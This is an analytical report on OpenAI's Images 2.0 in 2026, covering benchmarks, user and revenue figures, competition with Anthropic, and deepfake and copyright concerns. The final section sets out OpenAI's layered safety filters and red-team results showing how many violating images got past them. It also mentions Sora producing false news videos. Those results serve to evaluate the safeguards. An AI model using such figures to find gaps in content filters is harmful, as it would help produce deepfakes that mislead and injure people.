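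Votes also show how often a model wins, but not by how much. A model whose pictures were slightly better for every prompt would win every vote if voters always noticed, but it might lead by only a few points on a benchmark. Q-Judger's marks are coarse as well. A picture that already passes on a criterion gets no credit for improving unless it becomes good enough to excel, though a person comparing two pictures side by side might well see the difference.

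The prompts and the judges probably matter too, since Arena's visitors may care more about looks than accuracy. GenOlympiad provides some evidence for this. It used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to rate the beauty of the pictures from 0 to 10. Images 2.5 got 5.51 and Nano Banana Pro got 5.08, although Google's model had met the demands of far more prompts. An OpenAI model isn't the ideal judge of OpenAI's pictures, but its ratings are consistent with three rankings based on people's votes, where Nano Banana Pro was only in the middle.

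These explanations are compatible, and the evidence is strongest for Google's lack of progress. Because of that lack of progress, the record gap is a better measure of OpenAI's position against its main competitor than of how much image generation had improved.

### The best case for the remark

Altman's comparison makes more sense as a claim about new kinds of ability. Between GPT-3 and GPT-5, OpenAI turned a program that continued text into one that could reason, look things up and use tools. Thinking mode similarly let OpenAI's image generator research on the web, check its work and make sets of matching pictures for the first time. An image model that can't look anything up would have had to invent the headlines in Axios' mock newspaper. Benchmarks that score one picture at a time against a fixed prompt can easily miss such progress.

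An experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests how much reasoning first can help. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI language model, rewrite each prompt before Images 2.5 drew it. The share of tasks in which the picture met every requirement rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. For tasks with a hidden calculation, like the dice, it rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. That is a much bigger gain than OpenAI achieved by replacing gpt-image-2 with Images 2.5. Rewriting didn't help with perspective and three-dimensional shapes, where the share fell from 18.4% to 12.5%, presumably because a better description doesn't improve the model's ability to draw. The experiment used newer models than those available in April, so it is only a rough guide to what Thinking mode added.

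The argument still has limits. Much of the improvement comes from the language model, which OpenAI already had, and free users of Images 2.0 didn't get Thinking mode. Google already offered a version of Nano Banana 2 with web search. The image model's knowledge also seems to have lagged behind that of OpenAI's language models. According to the Gizmodo article, an X user attributed several pictures to Images 2.0 before its release, including a world map that had countries called "Ciger" and "Mharee" and put Nairobi in Saudi Arabia. OpenAI may have fixed such mistakes before the launch, but GPT-5 would have been very unlikely to make them in text.

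## Usage figures: whether image models bring users

A popular image model gets people to download a chatbot, but it is much harder to show that they keep using it. ChatGPT grew more slowly in the months around the launch of Images 2.0 than it had before. By August 2026, ChatGPT and Gemini each had a billion users by their owners' counts, but OpenAI counts weekly users and Google counts monthly users.

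### The Ghibli craze and the first Nano Banana

The most quoted figure is Altman's claim that ChatGPT gained a million new users in a single hour during the Ghibli craze, but that rate clearly didn't last. Nelson's *Image Model Updates Drive 6.5x More AI App Downloads* cites an Appfigures estimate that ChatGPT gained about 12 million more downloads in the 28 days after the GPT-4o image launch than it would have at its pre-launch rate. That averages about 18,000 extra downloads an hour, though the estimate misses people who signed up on the web without downloading the app.

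Google did even better with the original Nano Banana in August 2025. Appfigures put Gemini's extra downloads at 22 million over the same length of time. Google researchers Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) report in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* that 10 million people started using the Gemini app within a week of the launch. In September, Google credited the model with 23 million new users, according to 9to5Google.

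On average, image and video launches brought 6.5 times as many extra downloads as ordinary model releases. Nelson suggests this is because people can see at a glance what an image tool does, while a better chatbot answer is hard to show in a screenshot. But the average includes two of the industry's biggest crazes, so a routine image update would probably bring fewer. It also leaves out the biggest surge, an estimated 28 million extra downloads after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a text model, in January 2025. Nelson reasonably excluded it because DeepSeek went from obscurity to worldwide fame almost overnight.

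### What else changed at Google in autumn 2025

Gemini's monthly users rose from 450 million in July 2025 to 650 million in October. The app was already growing before Nano Banana, up from 350 million users in March, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini surges past 650 million users as AI race heats up* (2025). At that pace of about 25 million a month, it would have gained roughly 75 million users by October anyway, 125 million fewer than it did. Google credited Nano Banana with 23 million users in September, less than a fifth of that difference. More people must have come for the images later in the autumn, but nobody outside Google knows how many.

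Google also made many other changes in those months. In Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Sundar Pichai described new Pixel 10 phones with a chip designed to run Gemini, and "deep integrations" of Gemini into the Chrome browser. Students in many countries went back to school in the same period. Pichai attributed the growth only partly to Nano Banana.

Between August and November 2025, Gemini's monthly users grew by 30% and ChatGPT's by about 6%, according to estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower in ICAI's *Gemini’s monthly active user base grew 5 × faster than ChatGPT*. A new school year or general enthusiasm for chatbots should have helped both apps, so something specific to Google must explain most of the gap. That could still have been Nano Banana, the phones, Chrome or all three together.

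The next quarter gives less support to the idea that images bring users. Google released the much better Nano Banana Pro in November, yet Gemini gained only about 100 million users between October and the fourth-quarter report, half as many as in the previous quarter. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* also mentions "significantly higher engagement per user", but links it to Gemini 3, the new language model. Novelty may matter more than quality. People who had already turned themselves into figurines or cartoons had less reason to be amazed again, and many who were curious about Gemini had already installed it.

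### The first weeks of Images 2.0

OpenAI was in a similar position in April 2026, with a much better image model at a time when image generation was no longer new. ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users in February. OpenAI had missed its target of a billion by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026).

The launch had a modest effect. App downloads rose 11% from the week before, by Sensor Tower's estimate, but daily users and sessions rose only about 1%, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a hit in India*. Visits to the website rose 1.6%, by Similarweb's estimate. If weekly users also rose by 1%, ChatGPT gained about 9 million, less than a tenth of the number it needed to reach a billion. A change that small could have happened without the launch.

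The 11% rise in downloads was large in absolute terms because ChatGPT already had so many. The app was downloaded about 5 million times in India that week and about 2 million times in the United States. By 2025 India had accounted for 13.7% of all ChatGPT installs and the United States for 10.3%, according to Mathrubhumi's *India tops in ChatGPT installs*. If those shares still held, worldwide downloads that week were between 19 and 36 million, and the 11% rise meant roughly 2 to 3.6 million extra. The Ghibli craze had brought an average of 3 million extra a week. This is a rough estimate from old shares, and the two analytics firms use different methods, but it suggests that Images 2.0 attracted a respectable number of new people at first, though too few to make much difference to an app with 900 million users.

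OpenAI said that India had more users of Images 2.0 than any other country, but daily users there rose only about 3.4% in the launch week. Downloads grew faster in Pakistan, Vietnam and Indonesia, by as much as 79%. Better text in Asian scripts may have helped in some of these places, but the most popular uses in India don't depend on it much. According to OpenAI, people there mostly made avatars, studio-style portraits from ordinary photographs and fantasy scenes featuring themselves. Some restored old family photographs or designed tarot cards and made-up newspaper covers. Few of these uses resemble the "real work" OpenAI had advertised.

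The style of the pictures may be one reason the craze didn't repeat. OpenAI researcher Gabriel Goh said during the launch livestream that he was most excited about photorealism, and *OpenAI Unveils New Image Generator to Usher in an AI Slop 'Renaissance'* took this as the viral moment the company was hoping for. In 2025, people who saw a family portrait in the Ghibli style knew it came from ChatGPT, so each picture advertised the product. A realistic portrait looks like any other photograph, so friends who see it may never ask how to make one.

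Nobody seems to have published the share of people who downloaded ChatGPT for Images 2.0 and were still using it a month later, which would be the most useful figure. TechCrunch reported only on the first week, when even a passing fad would look successful. Sora's early success faded within months, which is a reason not to read too much into that first week.

### Three billion images a week

People made more images. A figure of one billion a week circulated around the launch of Images 2.0, and in September OpenAI reported more than 3 billion. The September figure combines ChatGPT with the API, so if the earlier one covered ChatGPT alone, part of the increase comes from counting more products. For example, if a third of September's images came through the API, ChatGPT's own output would have doubled rather than tripled.

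Even if the number of images did triple, that wouldn't mean the number of users had tripled. In Thinking mode, a single request can produce up to eight pictures, so the total can rise without anyone making more requests. Images 2.5 was also up to twice as fast, which makes it easier to try again when the first attempt isn't right. An online shop making pictures for its catalogue can also generate more in an afternoon than thousands of people making birthday cards.

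Google's image totals are also hard to interpret. People made more than 200 million images in the first week of Nano Banana and more than 50 billion by May 2026, according to Tucker-Ray and colleagues. That averages about 1.3 billion a week over roughly nine months. In August, Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) gave a rate of more than 150 million a day, or a little over a billion a week. Either people were making fewer images with Gemini by then, even as its number of users grew, or the 50 billion included images from Google's other products.

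Some uses of image generators do give people a reason to return. A shop needs new product photographs every season and a teacher needs new diagrams every term, while most people need only one cartoon picture of themselves. Tucker-Ray and colleagues used software to sort 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 into groups by topic, without looking at any individual prompt or picture. They found 375 groups of social and viral uses, 191 for marketing, 135 for product pictures, 66 for architecture and interiors, and 64 for education. These numbers don't show which uses were most common, because the groups varied in size and the researchers left out recreational uses that didn't match a known trend.

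### ChatGPT and Gemini up to December 2026

ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in August 2026, about three and a half months after Images 2.0 launched. OpenAI had already announced more than a billion active users on 31 July, but that total covered all its products, including Codex, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). US media blamed the delay on competition. OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion by late September, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, which also gives the August date for ChatGPT.

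Google reported 950 million monthly Gemini users in July, according to IANS's *Gemini app now has 950 million monthly active users* (2026), and announced a billion on 11 August. In late October it still said only that it had more than a billion, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The table lists weekly and monthly counts separately.

| Date | ChatGPT, weekly users | Gemini app, monthly users | Source |
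|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | – | 350 million | Storyboard18 |
| July 2025 | over 700 million | 450 million | Radar Digital, Storyboard18 |
| October 2025 | – | over 650 million | Alphabet |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | – | over 750 million | Alphabet |
| February 2026 | over 900 million | – | DoNews |
| May 2026 | – | 900 million | The News in Data |
| July 2026 | – | 950 million | IANS |
| August 2026 | 1 billion | over 1 billion | The News in Data, Google |
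| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion | – | The News in Data |
| October 2026 | – | over 1 billion | Rijo |
| December 2026 | over 1.2 billion | – | DoNews |

A weekly count is stricter, since someone who opens an app once a month appears in the monthly total but in only one of the four weekly totals. The companies' counts may also be too high. In May, when Google claimed 900 million monthly users for Gemini, Sensor Tower estimated 662 million for Gemini and 1.1 billion for ChatGPT. OpenAI's total can include the same person more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. In a 2025 study, researchers at OpenAI and several universities said they counted logged-out users by browser cookie, so someone with a phone and a laptop could appear as two users. It isn't clear whether OpenAI still counts this way.

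Despite these problems, changes in one company's count are informative if its counting method stays the same. ChatGPT gained about 200 million weekly users in the seven months before late February 2026, or nearly 29 million a month. It then took until August to gain another 100 million, or about 18 million a month. Images 2.0 came out in the middle of that slower period. Growth might have been even slower without it, but there is no sign of the boost OpenAI could have hoped for.

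The increase from 1 billion users in August to 1.2 billion in late September is the one most likely to reflect a new image model, because OpenAI released Images 2.5, with features for sharing prompts, on 8 September. But OpenAI described the new figure as "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which may again include people who used only its other products. The school year had also just started. If Images 2.5 had caused the increase, another might have been expected after OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November, but the company was still citing about 1.2 billion in December.

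Competitors' growth also suggests that image models don't have a strong effect on usage. ChatGPT's share of the prompts that Americans sent to seven AI assistants fell from 70% in January to 50% in June, according to figures from the research firm Comscore that Rijo reports. Gemini's share rose from 17% to 30%. Voters preferred OpenAI's image model for the last two of those months. Comscore didn't publish its margins of error, but a 20-point fall is large.

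Claude's growth is even more informative because Anthropic had no image generator. Similarweb estimated that Claude's mobile app grew from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later, The News in Data reports. Claude started from a small base, so its percentage growth isn't comparable with ChatGPT's, but it still gained nearly 150 million users on phones, where images are supposed to matter most.

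The evidence that people stay is somewhat better for Gemini. Its daily users tripled in the year to July 2026, while its monthly users roughly doubled, so the average user was opening the app more often. Nano Banana may have introduced many of them to Gemini, but they probably had other reasons to return. Google says that 63% of users talk to the app aloud, and it also mentions schoolwork, live help through the phone's camera and booking rides.

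### Free users, subscribers and advertisers

More users don't necessarily bring in more money. In the 28 days after the GPT-4o image launch in 2025, spending in the ChatGPT app rose by about $70 million, according to Nelson. After Nano Banana launched the same year, spending in the Gemini app rose by only about $181,000, even though Gemini gained nearly twice as many extra downloads. That works out at almost $6 per extra download for ChatGPT and less than a cent for Gemini.

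The $6 is a misleading measure of what each new user spent, because existing users who upgraded to a paid plan would also have contributed. At $20 a month, $70 million equals 3.5 million Plus subscriptions. OpenAI was also short of chips and limited how many images people could make, which gave keen users a reason to pay for a larger allowance. Google could set looser limits. It also sells AI plans through Google One, its storage subscription, so the Gemini app's figures may miss some purchases.

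Revenue per install also varies by country. By 2025, American users accounted for over 38% of the ChatGPT app's revenue but only 10.3% of its installs, so an American install brought in nearly four times the average. India had the most installs. A launch that was most popular in India, with the sharpest increases in Pakistan, Vietnam and Indonesia, would therefore add more to ChatGPT's user count than to its subscription income.

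OpenAI's paying audience grew quickly in 2026. By December ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, compared with the 50 million OpenAI had reported in February, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. The February figure left out business plans, which had another 9 million paying users at the time, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. With those included, the total rose from about 59 million to 100 million, or roughly 70% rather than doubling, while weekly users rose by a third. The share of users who paid therefore went from about 6.6% to 8.3%.

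The available evidence doesn't support giving images much of the credit for that. Thinking mode gave people a reason to subscribe, but so did Codex and, by December, Dots, an agent that works on long-running tasks for paying customers. OpenAI hasn't published how many people subscribed because of images. It put the basic version of Images 2.0 on the free tier and made Images 2.5 available to every user, which suggests it wanted image generation to attract people at least as much as it wanted to charge for it.

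Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from people who never subscribe. It shows adverts only to people on the Free and Go plans, and by 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had used its advertising service, which was available in 89 countries, according to Radar Digital. A student in Jakarta who makes portraits for free may therefore bring OpenAI some revenue, though how much depends on what advertisers will pay to reach Indonesians.

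Google has published even less about how much revenue its users bring in. Rijo found that Alphabet's results for the third quarter of 2026 don't give the Gemini app's revenue or the number of paying AI subscribers, and don't mention advertising in the app. Google's paid subscriptions rose from 300 million to 325 million around the time of Nano Banana Pro, but most of those are for services such as YouTube Premium and extra storage. In October 2026 Google took its two stronger Gemini models away from free users and offered the new Gemini 4 Argon to consumers only on paid plans. These are mainly language models, so Google seems to think better answers are more likely than better pictures to persuade people to pay.

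OpenAI may also be losing interest in the size of its audience. In early December its president, Greg Brockman, told employees to prioritize a measure of the present value of future revenue and give less weight to the number of active users, according to a Bloomberg report that Radar Digital cites. By that measure, a surge of users drawn by image generation would be worth very little if they neither subscribed nor interested advertisers.

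## Revenue and business adoption: the contest with Anthropic

Anthropic, which had no image generator, probably overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the spring of 2026, the quarter when OpenAI released Images 2.0. OpenAI's sales to businesses then doubled over the summer. Demand for its image models reportedly helped, but businesses spent most of their AI money on programming, where images matter much less.

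Images 2.0 could still have helped OpenAI against Anthropic. Claude can't make an advertising photograph, so a company that wants both photographs and code needs a second supplier. Anthropic would lose customers if companies prefer to buy everything in one place. If they are happy to pay several suppliers, OpenAI would gain some sales without Anthropic losing any.

### Claude Design and Claude Motion

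In March 2026 Anthropic was deliberately staying out of audio, image and video generation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*. That still seems to be true of images and video in December. In November the menu on Anthropic's *Claude Design* product page listed the company's models as Mythos, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, all language models.

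Anthropic did start to sell tools for visual work, though. It launched Claude Design on 17 April, four days before Images 2.0, according to Anthropic (2026). The launches were too close together for either to have been a response to the other. A user describes a slide deck, web page or app screen, and Claude builds a first version. The user can then edit the text directly, comment on one element, or move sliders to change the spacing and colours. Claude can also read a company's code and design files and apply the company's usual colours and fonts to every project. Anthropic first offered the product to paying subscribers and switched it off by default for large organisations.

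By October, Claude Design was available on every plan, including the free one. Anthropic also introduced Claude Motion, which makes short animations for uses such as board presentations and saves them as video files. Claude writes code that moves text, charts and shapes around the screen. The tool "doesn't use a video generation model", according to Anthropic's *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026), so it can't produce realistic footage or artificial people. Users can continue working on an animation in software from other companies, including Adobe, Runway and Luma AI.

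### A slide made of code and a slide made of pixels

One example is a slide for a bakery chain's board, with a title, a photograph of bread and a bar chart showing sales of €120,000, €150,000 and €180,000 in three quarters.

A language model writes the slide as instructions for another program to carry out. The instructions might put the title at the top in a certain font and draw each bar 2 pixels tall for every €1,000, which makes the bars 240, 300 and 360 pixels tall. If the last figure should have been €165,000, someone can change that number, and the third bar shrinks to 330 pixels while everything else stays in place. Likewise, the code can store the company's shade of green once and use it everywhere.

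An image model delivers the slide as a finished picture of about 2.4 million pixels (2,048 by 1,152). The file doesn't record which pixels belong to the third bar, so the user can't fix the bar by correcting a number and has to ask for a new version. The model may then draw the bar at the wrong height, and the board might not notice if it was slightly too tall. The model may also change something else, as it did when Engadget asked only for a transparent background and the model changed the cat as well.

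An image model is better than code for the photograph, because it can produce a floury crust in morning light from one sentence. Code works well for rectangles, lines and text, but drawing that crust would take thousands of small shapes, and the result would probably still look like a drawing.

Code is therefore better for charts, tables, forms and anything else that people will revise, while an image model is better for photographs, illustrations and posters, where the overall look matters most. The best version of the bakery slide would combine the two, with a generated photograph in a layout written in code. A Claude user can make that slide too, but has to get the photograph elsewhere and upload it.

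### Mock-ups in Codex

OpenAI could combine the two methods in Codex. For a programmer building an app for runners, Codex can have the image model draw three possible opening screens. The programmer picks one, and Codex examines the picture and writes code for a matching screen with a working map and buttons. This lets the programmer settle the layout and mood before there is any code to change. The image model can also supply finished parts of the app, such as an icon or a background illustration.

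However, a mock-up shows only one screen at one moment, so Codex has to guess what happens when a runner has a very long name or turns the phone sideways. It also has to estimate the font and spacing. Claude Design avoids some of this guesswork because its prototypes are already code. Users can click through them, and Claude can pass the design to Claude Code with a single instruction. Anthropic's method is probably better for an ordinary business form, but OpenAI's has a clear advantage for a game or an app with distinctive artwork.

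Codex was growing quickly before OpenAI added image generation to it in mid-April. Simo wrote on X in March that it had more than two million weekly users, roughly four times as many as in January, according to Quartz. Those users must have come for reasons other than image generation. Quartz mentions a new version of the Codex app and GPT-5.4, a language model for professional work. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many Codex users make pictures.

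### Revenue and the stock market listing

Anthropic's revenue figures are more reliable than OpenAI's, because most come from the registration statement it had to file before selling shares to the public. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reported that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. The investment site Augment, in *Anthropic's S-1*, put first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion, which leaves about $11.5 billion for the second quarter. 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, reported that an updated filing gave third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion.

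OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from investor calls, leaked documents and executives' interviews. Its revenue rose from about $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). 孙 puts second-quarter growth at 17%, which implies first-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion.

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic revenue |
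|---|---|---|
| First | about $5.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Second | about $6.7 billion | about $11.5 billion |
| Third | $10 billion | $17 billion |

The two columns aren't fully comparable. According to 凤凰网科技, when a cloud company such as Amazon sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales. Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half. Even if all of that went to cloud partners, subtracting it would leave Anthropic with about $13.1 billion in revenue, slightly more than OpenAI's roughly $12.4 billion. Anthropic's lead over those six months could have been very small, but by the third quarter it was probably too large to be due to the accounting difference alone.

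Much of Anthropic's growth came from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Introducing Labs* says the product went from a research preview to "a billion-dollar product in six months". An investor's page, inter.capital, put Claude Code's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. There seem to be no comparable public figures for Claude Cowork.

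Anthropic's growth then slowed. Its revenue rose about 47% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second, and it returned to an operating loss, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI grew slightly faster in the same months. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, said business revenue had doubled from the previous quarter, consumer revenue had risen 20%, and each now made up about half of the total. If those figures are right, businesses accounted for roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's $3.3 billion increase.

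The recovery didn't last. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September and about the same at the end of November, some 20% below its internal target. The figures come from a *Wall Street Journal* report that cites anonymous sources. Annualised revenue is also a loose measure, and OpenAI wouldn't tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) says the company combines money from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products.

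Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion and raised $81 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering. On 4 December its shares were trading 45% above the offer price. OpenAI had been seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but had lowered its target and postponed its own listing until 2027.

This result matters for the theory that OpenAI released Images 2.0 partly to impress investors with a bigger audience. When Anthropic filed draft IPO papers in June, Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott said the listing would show "whether the market thinks AI is a consumer story or an enterprise story", according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Elliott considered Claude uncompetitive as a consumer product, but investors valued Anthropic more highly than OpenAI, which had far more users. OpenAI's executives couldn't have known that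 in April, so they may have hoped that a viral image model would raise the share price.

### Which companies businesses pay

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, publishes the share of its customers that pay each AI company. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that this index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts any payment during the month. A $20 subscription therefore counts as much as a contract worth millions. Ramp has no obvious interest in which AI company wins, but businesses that use its cards may not be typical.

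By this measure, Anthropic took the lead in May, the month after OpenAI released Images 2.0, by 41% to 39%, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026). Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* that OpenAI was recovering by August. It still trailed in October, when 44.8% of the businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's own analysis, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

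Only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI that month, so at least 28.6% must have paid both companies. That is about 70% of OpenAI's customers in the sample, which means most of them weren't choosing between the two. A business that pays both can write its software with Claude and make its pictures with ChatGPT. The news site VentureBeat did something similar when it illustrated Franzen's article about Anthropic's listing with a picture made in ChatGPT Images 2.5.

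Anthropic's lead looks larger in spending than in number of customers. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic took 55% of what businesses spent on AI through APIs, up from 40% a year earlier. OpenAI's share rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it had a reason to present the numbers in Anthropic's favour, but the companies' revenue shows the same trend.

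A strong position in images wasn't enough to protect Google's share of the business market, which Menlo estimates fell by more than half. Google had Nano Banana Pro, Nano Banana 2 and a leading video model, and sold them through its own cloud platform. Its sales may still have grown, because business spending on AI increased more than fivefold in the year, and it might have lost even more share without good image models.

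### How much images contributed

The best evidence that images brought in business revenue is a report by The Information about OpenAI's third quarter. According to 孙's account of the report, demand for image models and two language models, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, drove sales through OpenAI's API. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) also mentions the image models, but it relies on the same report, so it isn't independent confirmation. Neither account says how much revenue came from images, and no public figure seems to separate it from the rest of OpenAI's revenue.

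By September, people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models. If a tenth of those came through the API at an average price of 5 cents, they brought in $15 million a week, or about $195 million a quarter. That is only 2% of OpenAI's revenue, or 4% of its revenue from businesses. Both the share and the price are guesses, and if businesses made half of the images at the same price, the total would be almost $1 billion a quarter. These estimates also leave out revenue from people who subscribed to ChatGPT for its images.

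The timing of the growth doesn't show what caused it. OpenAI averaged about $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter, but a rate of $50 billion a year is almost $4.2 billion a month, so sales must have sped up towards the end. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Images 2.5 less than a week apart in early September. It also cut prices and sold more agents, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits both changes along with the new models.

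October and November are more informative. OpenAI still led the blind votes on images and released another image model on 4 November, but its annualised revenue stayed flat. The *Journal* partly blamed customers' cool reception of GPT-6.2, a language model. The whole market was also slowing. Kharazian found that businesses' spending on tokens, which excludes subscriptions, rose only 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic in October. Even so, if images had been central to OpenAI's business sales, its lead in images should have protected those sales more.

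Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed Anthropic's weaker summer mainly to how useful the models were in practice, saying that people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by Astra.

Data on AI spending by department also suggest that images were marginal. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and customer service for 13.3%. Marketing, design, sales and all other departments shared the remaining 14.7%. OpenAI was targeting these departments when it advertised Images 2.0 for posters and charts. The engineering figure may include some image spending, since building gpt-image-2 into a shopping app would probably count as engineering.

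Generating pictures also uses much less paid computing than running agents. The top 1% of businesses on Ramp spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI in October. At 40 cents each, the price of Willison's large raccoon puzzle, that would buy 25,500 pictures, or more than 1,000 per working day. No designer could look at that many, but a coding agent can easily run up large usage bills by working for hours and rereading its own code. Usage-based sales of this kind supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. The main exception among image buyers is a company like Canva, which passes generated images on to millions of customers.

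This evidence suggests that Images 2.0 was a useful extra for OpenAI to sell to companies that already used Claude. Some of them evidently bought it, but there is little sign that they left Anthropic because of it.

### Whether a narrow range helped Anthropic

Simo's "wake-up call" speech implied that Anthropic was winning because it did fewer things. Current and former employees described problems with OpenAI's broader approach, telling the *Journal* that compute often moved between teams on short notice and that the company's strategy was sometimes hard to follow, according to The Decoder. A web-browsing agent reportedly lost most of its users because people didn't know what it was for.

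The companies' losses fit this view, but they reflect OpenAI's free users more than its number of products. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, or about 4 cents per dollar of revenue. OpenAI lost about $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third, and its figures exclude stock-based pay, which Anthropic's include. Most of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay nothing, and answering their questions would be expensive even if OpenAI had never offered image generation.

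Limited computing capacity is a better argument for Anthropic's approach. The company disclosed that it had at times wanted more capacity than cloud providers would supply. An image generator would have competed with Claude Code for chips, much as Sora competed with Spud at OpenAI. Anthropic's customers were paying for as much coding as it could provide, so it would have given up coding sales to enter a market where OpenAI and Google were already strong.

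By December, Anthropic's product range had grown to include tools for documents, slides, dashboards, animation, security and science. All of them ran on language models, so the company didn't have to train a separate model to generate images. Its customers did want visual work, and by October they had made more than 45 million documents, slide decks and designs in Claude since Anthropic built those tools into every conversation. Anthropic could meet that demand with its existing models, except when customers needed photographs.

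## Safety tests, deepfakes and copyright

OpenAI stopped offering a tool for making fake video when it closed Sora, but Images 2.0 made fake photographs, documents and news pages more convincing, and ChatGPT had hundreds of times as many users as Sora. The copyright problem also remained, because a studio can object to a still image of its characters as easily as to a video.

### Sora's record

Sora's users made videos of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. OpenAI cracked down only after family estates and an actors' union protested, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). OpenAI had designed Sora to block living public figures who hadn't consented, and all three men were dead, which may explain how the videos got through. Advocacy groups and academics also warned about sexual and other images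 made without people's permission.

Sora could also make false news videos without depicting a celebrity. In October 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that Sora produced convincing videos of false claims 80% of the time when asked. NewsGuard also sells safety services to AI companies, so it has some commercial interest in finding problems.

Film studios were more concerned about their characters. OpenAI at first expected rights holders to opt out if they didn't want their characters in Sora. The Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade group, complained that infringing videos were spreading, and Altman promised rights holders more control. The licence from Disney would have settled the dispute over characters for one studio. After Sora closed, Disney said it would keep working with AI platforms while embracing technologies that "respect IP and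 the rights of creators".

Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a nonprofit that campaigns against deceptive AI, wasn't sorry to see Sora go, but he was angry that companies seemed to change course for business reasons and not because of the harm they had done. He told The Verge, in an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that Sora had "normalized" a world in which people can't tell if a clip is real, whether it's a joke or war footage from Iran, and he expected the effects to outlast the app.

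ChatGPT's image generator, which OpenAI kept, had been more permissive than Sora. In 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to show fifteen well-known people at a protest. Sora was highly restricted, but ChatGPT's GPT-4o image generator allowed images of about half of them, including JD Vance and Kamala Harris, Columbia Journalism Review reported.

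### Three checks on a picture

OpenAI acknowledged that, without safeguards, Images 2.0 was realistic enough to make more convincing political and sexual deepfakes. It relied on three checks. If someone uploads a photograph of a mayor and asks ChatGPT to show the mayor taking a bribe, software first reads the request and can refuse it before it reaches the image model. A safety model, trained to reason about OpenAI's policies, then examines the text and photograph together. If it finds no violation, the image model draws the picture, and the safety model examines the result before the user sees it, because an innocent-sounding request can still produce a harmful picture.

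OpenAI tested the system with prompts written to provoke violations, such as violent or sexual images. An AI grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. It then measured how many of the violating images its filters would have caught.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke OpenAI's policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
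| Caught by checking the request | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by checking images | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

The filters missed 27 of 3,112 pictures (about 0.9%) in Instant mode and 58 of 6,944 (about 0.8%) in Thinking mode, so the two modes were about equally safe after filtering.

OpenAI had trained Thinking mode to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures, so it produced far fewer prohibited images than Instant mode. Its filters caught a smaller share of those that remained, perhaps because the most obvious cases were already gone. Instant mode, the only one available to free users, relied much more on its filters. If someone bypassed them, more than a fifth of these prompts would have produced a prohibited image.

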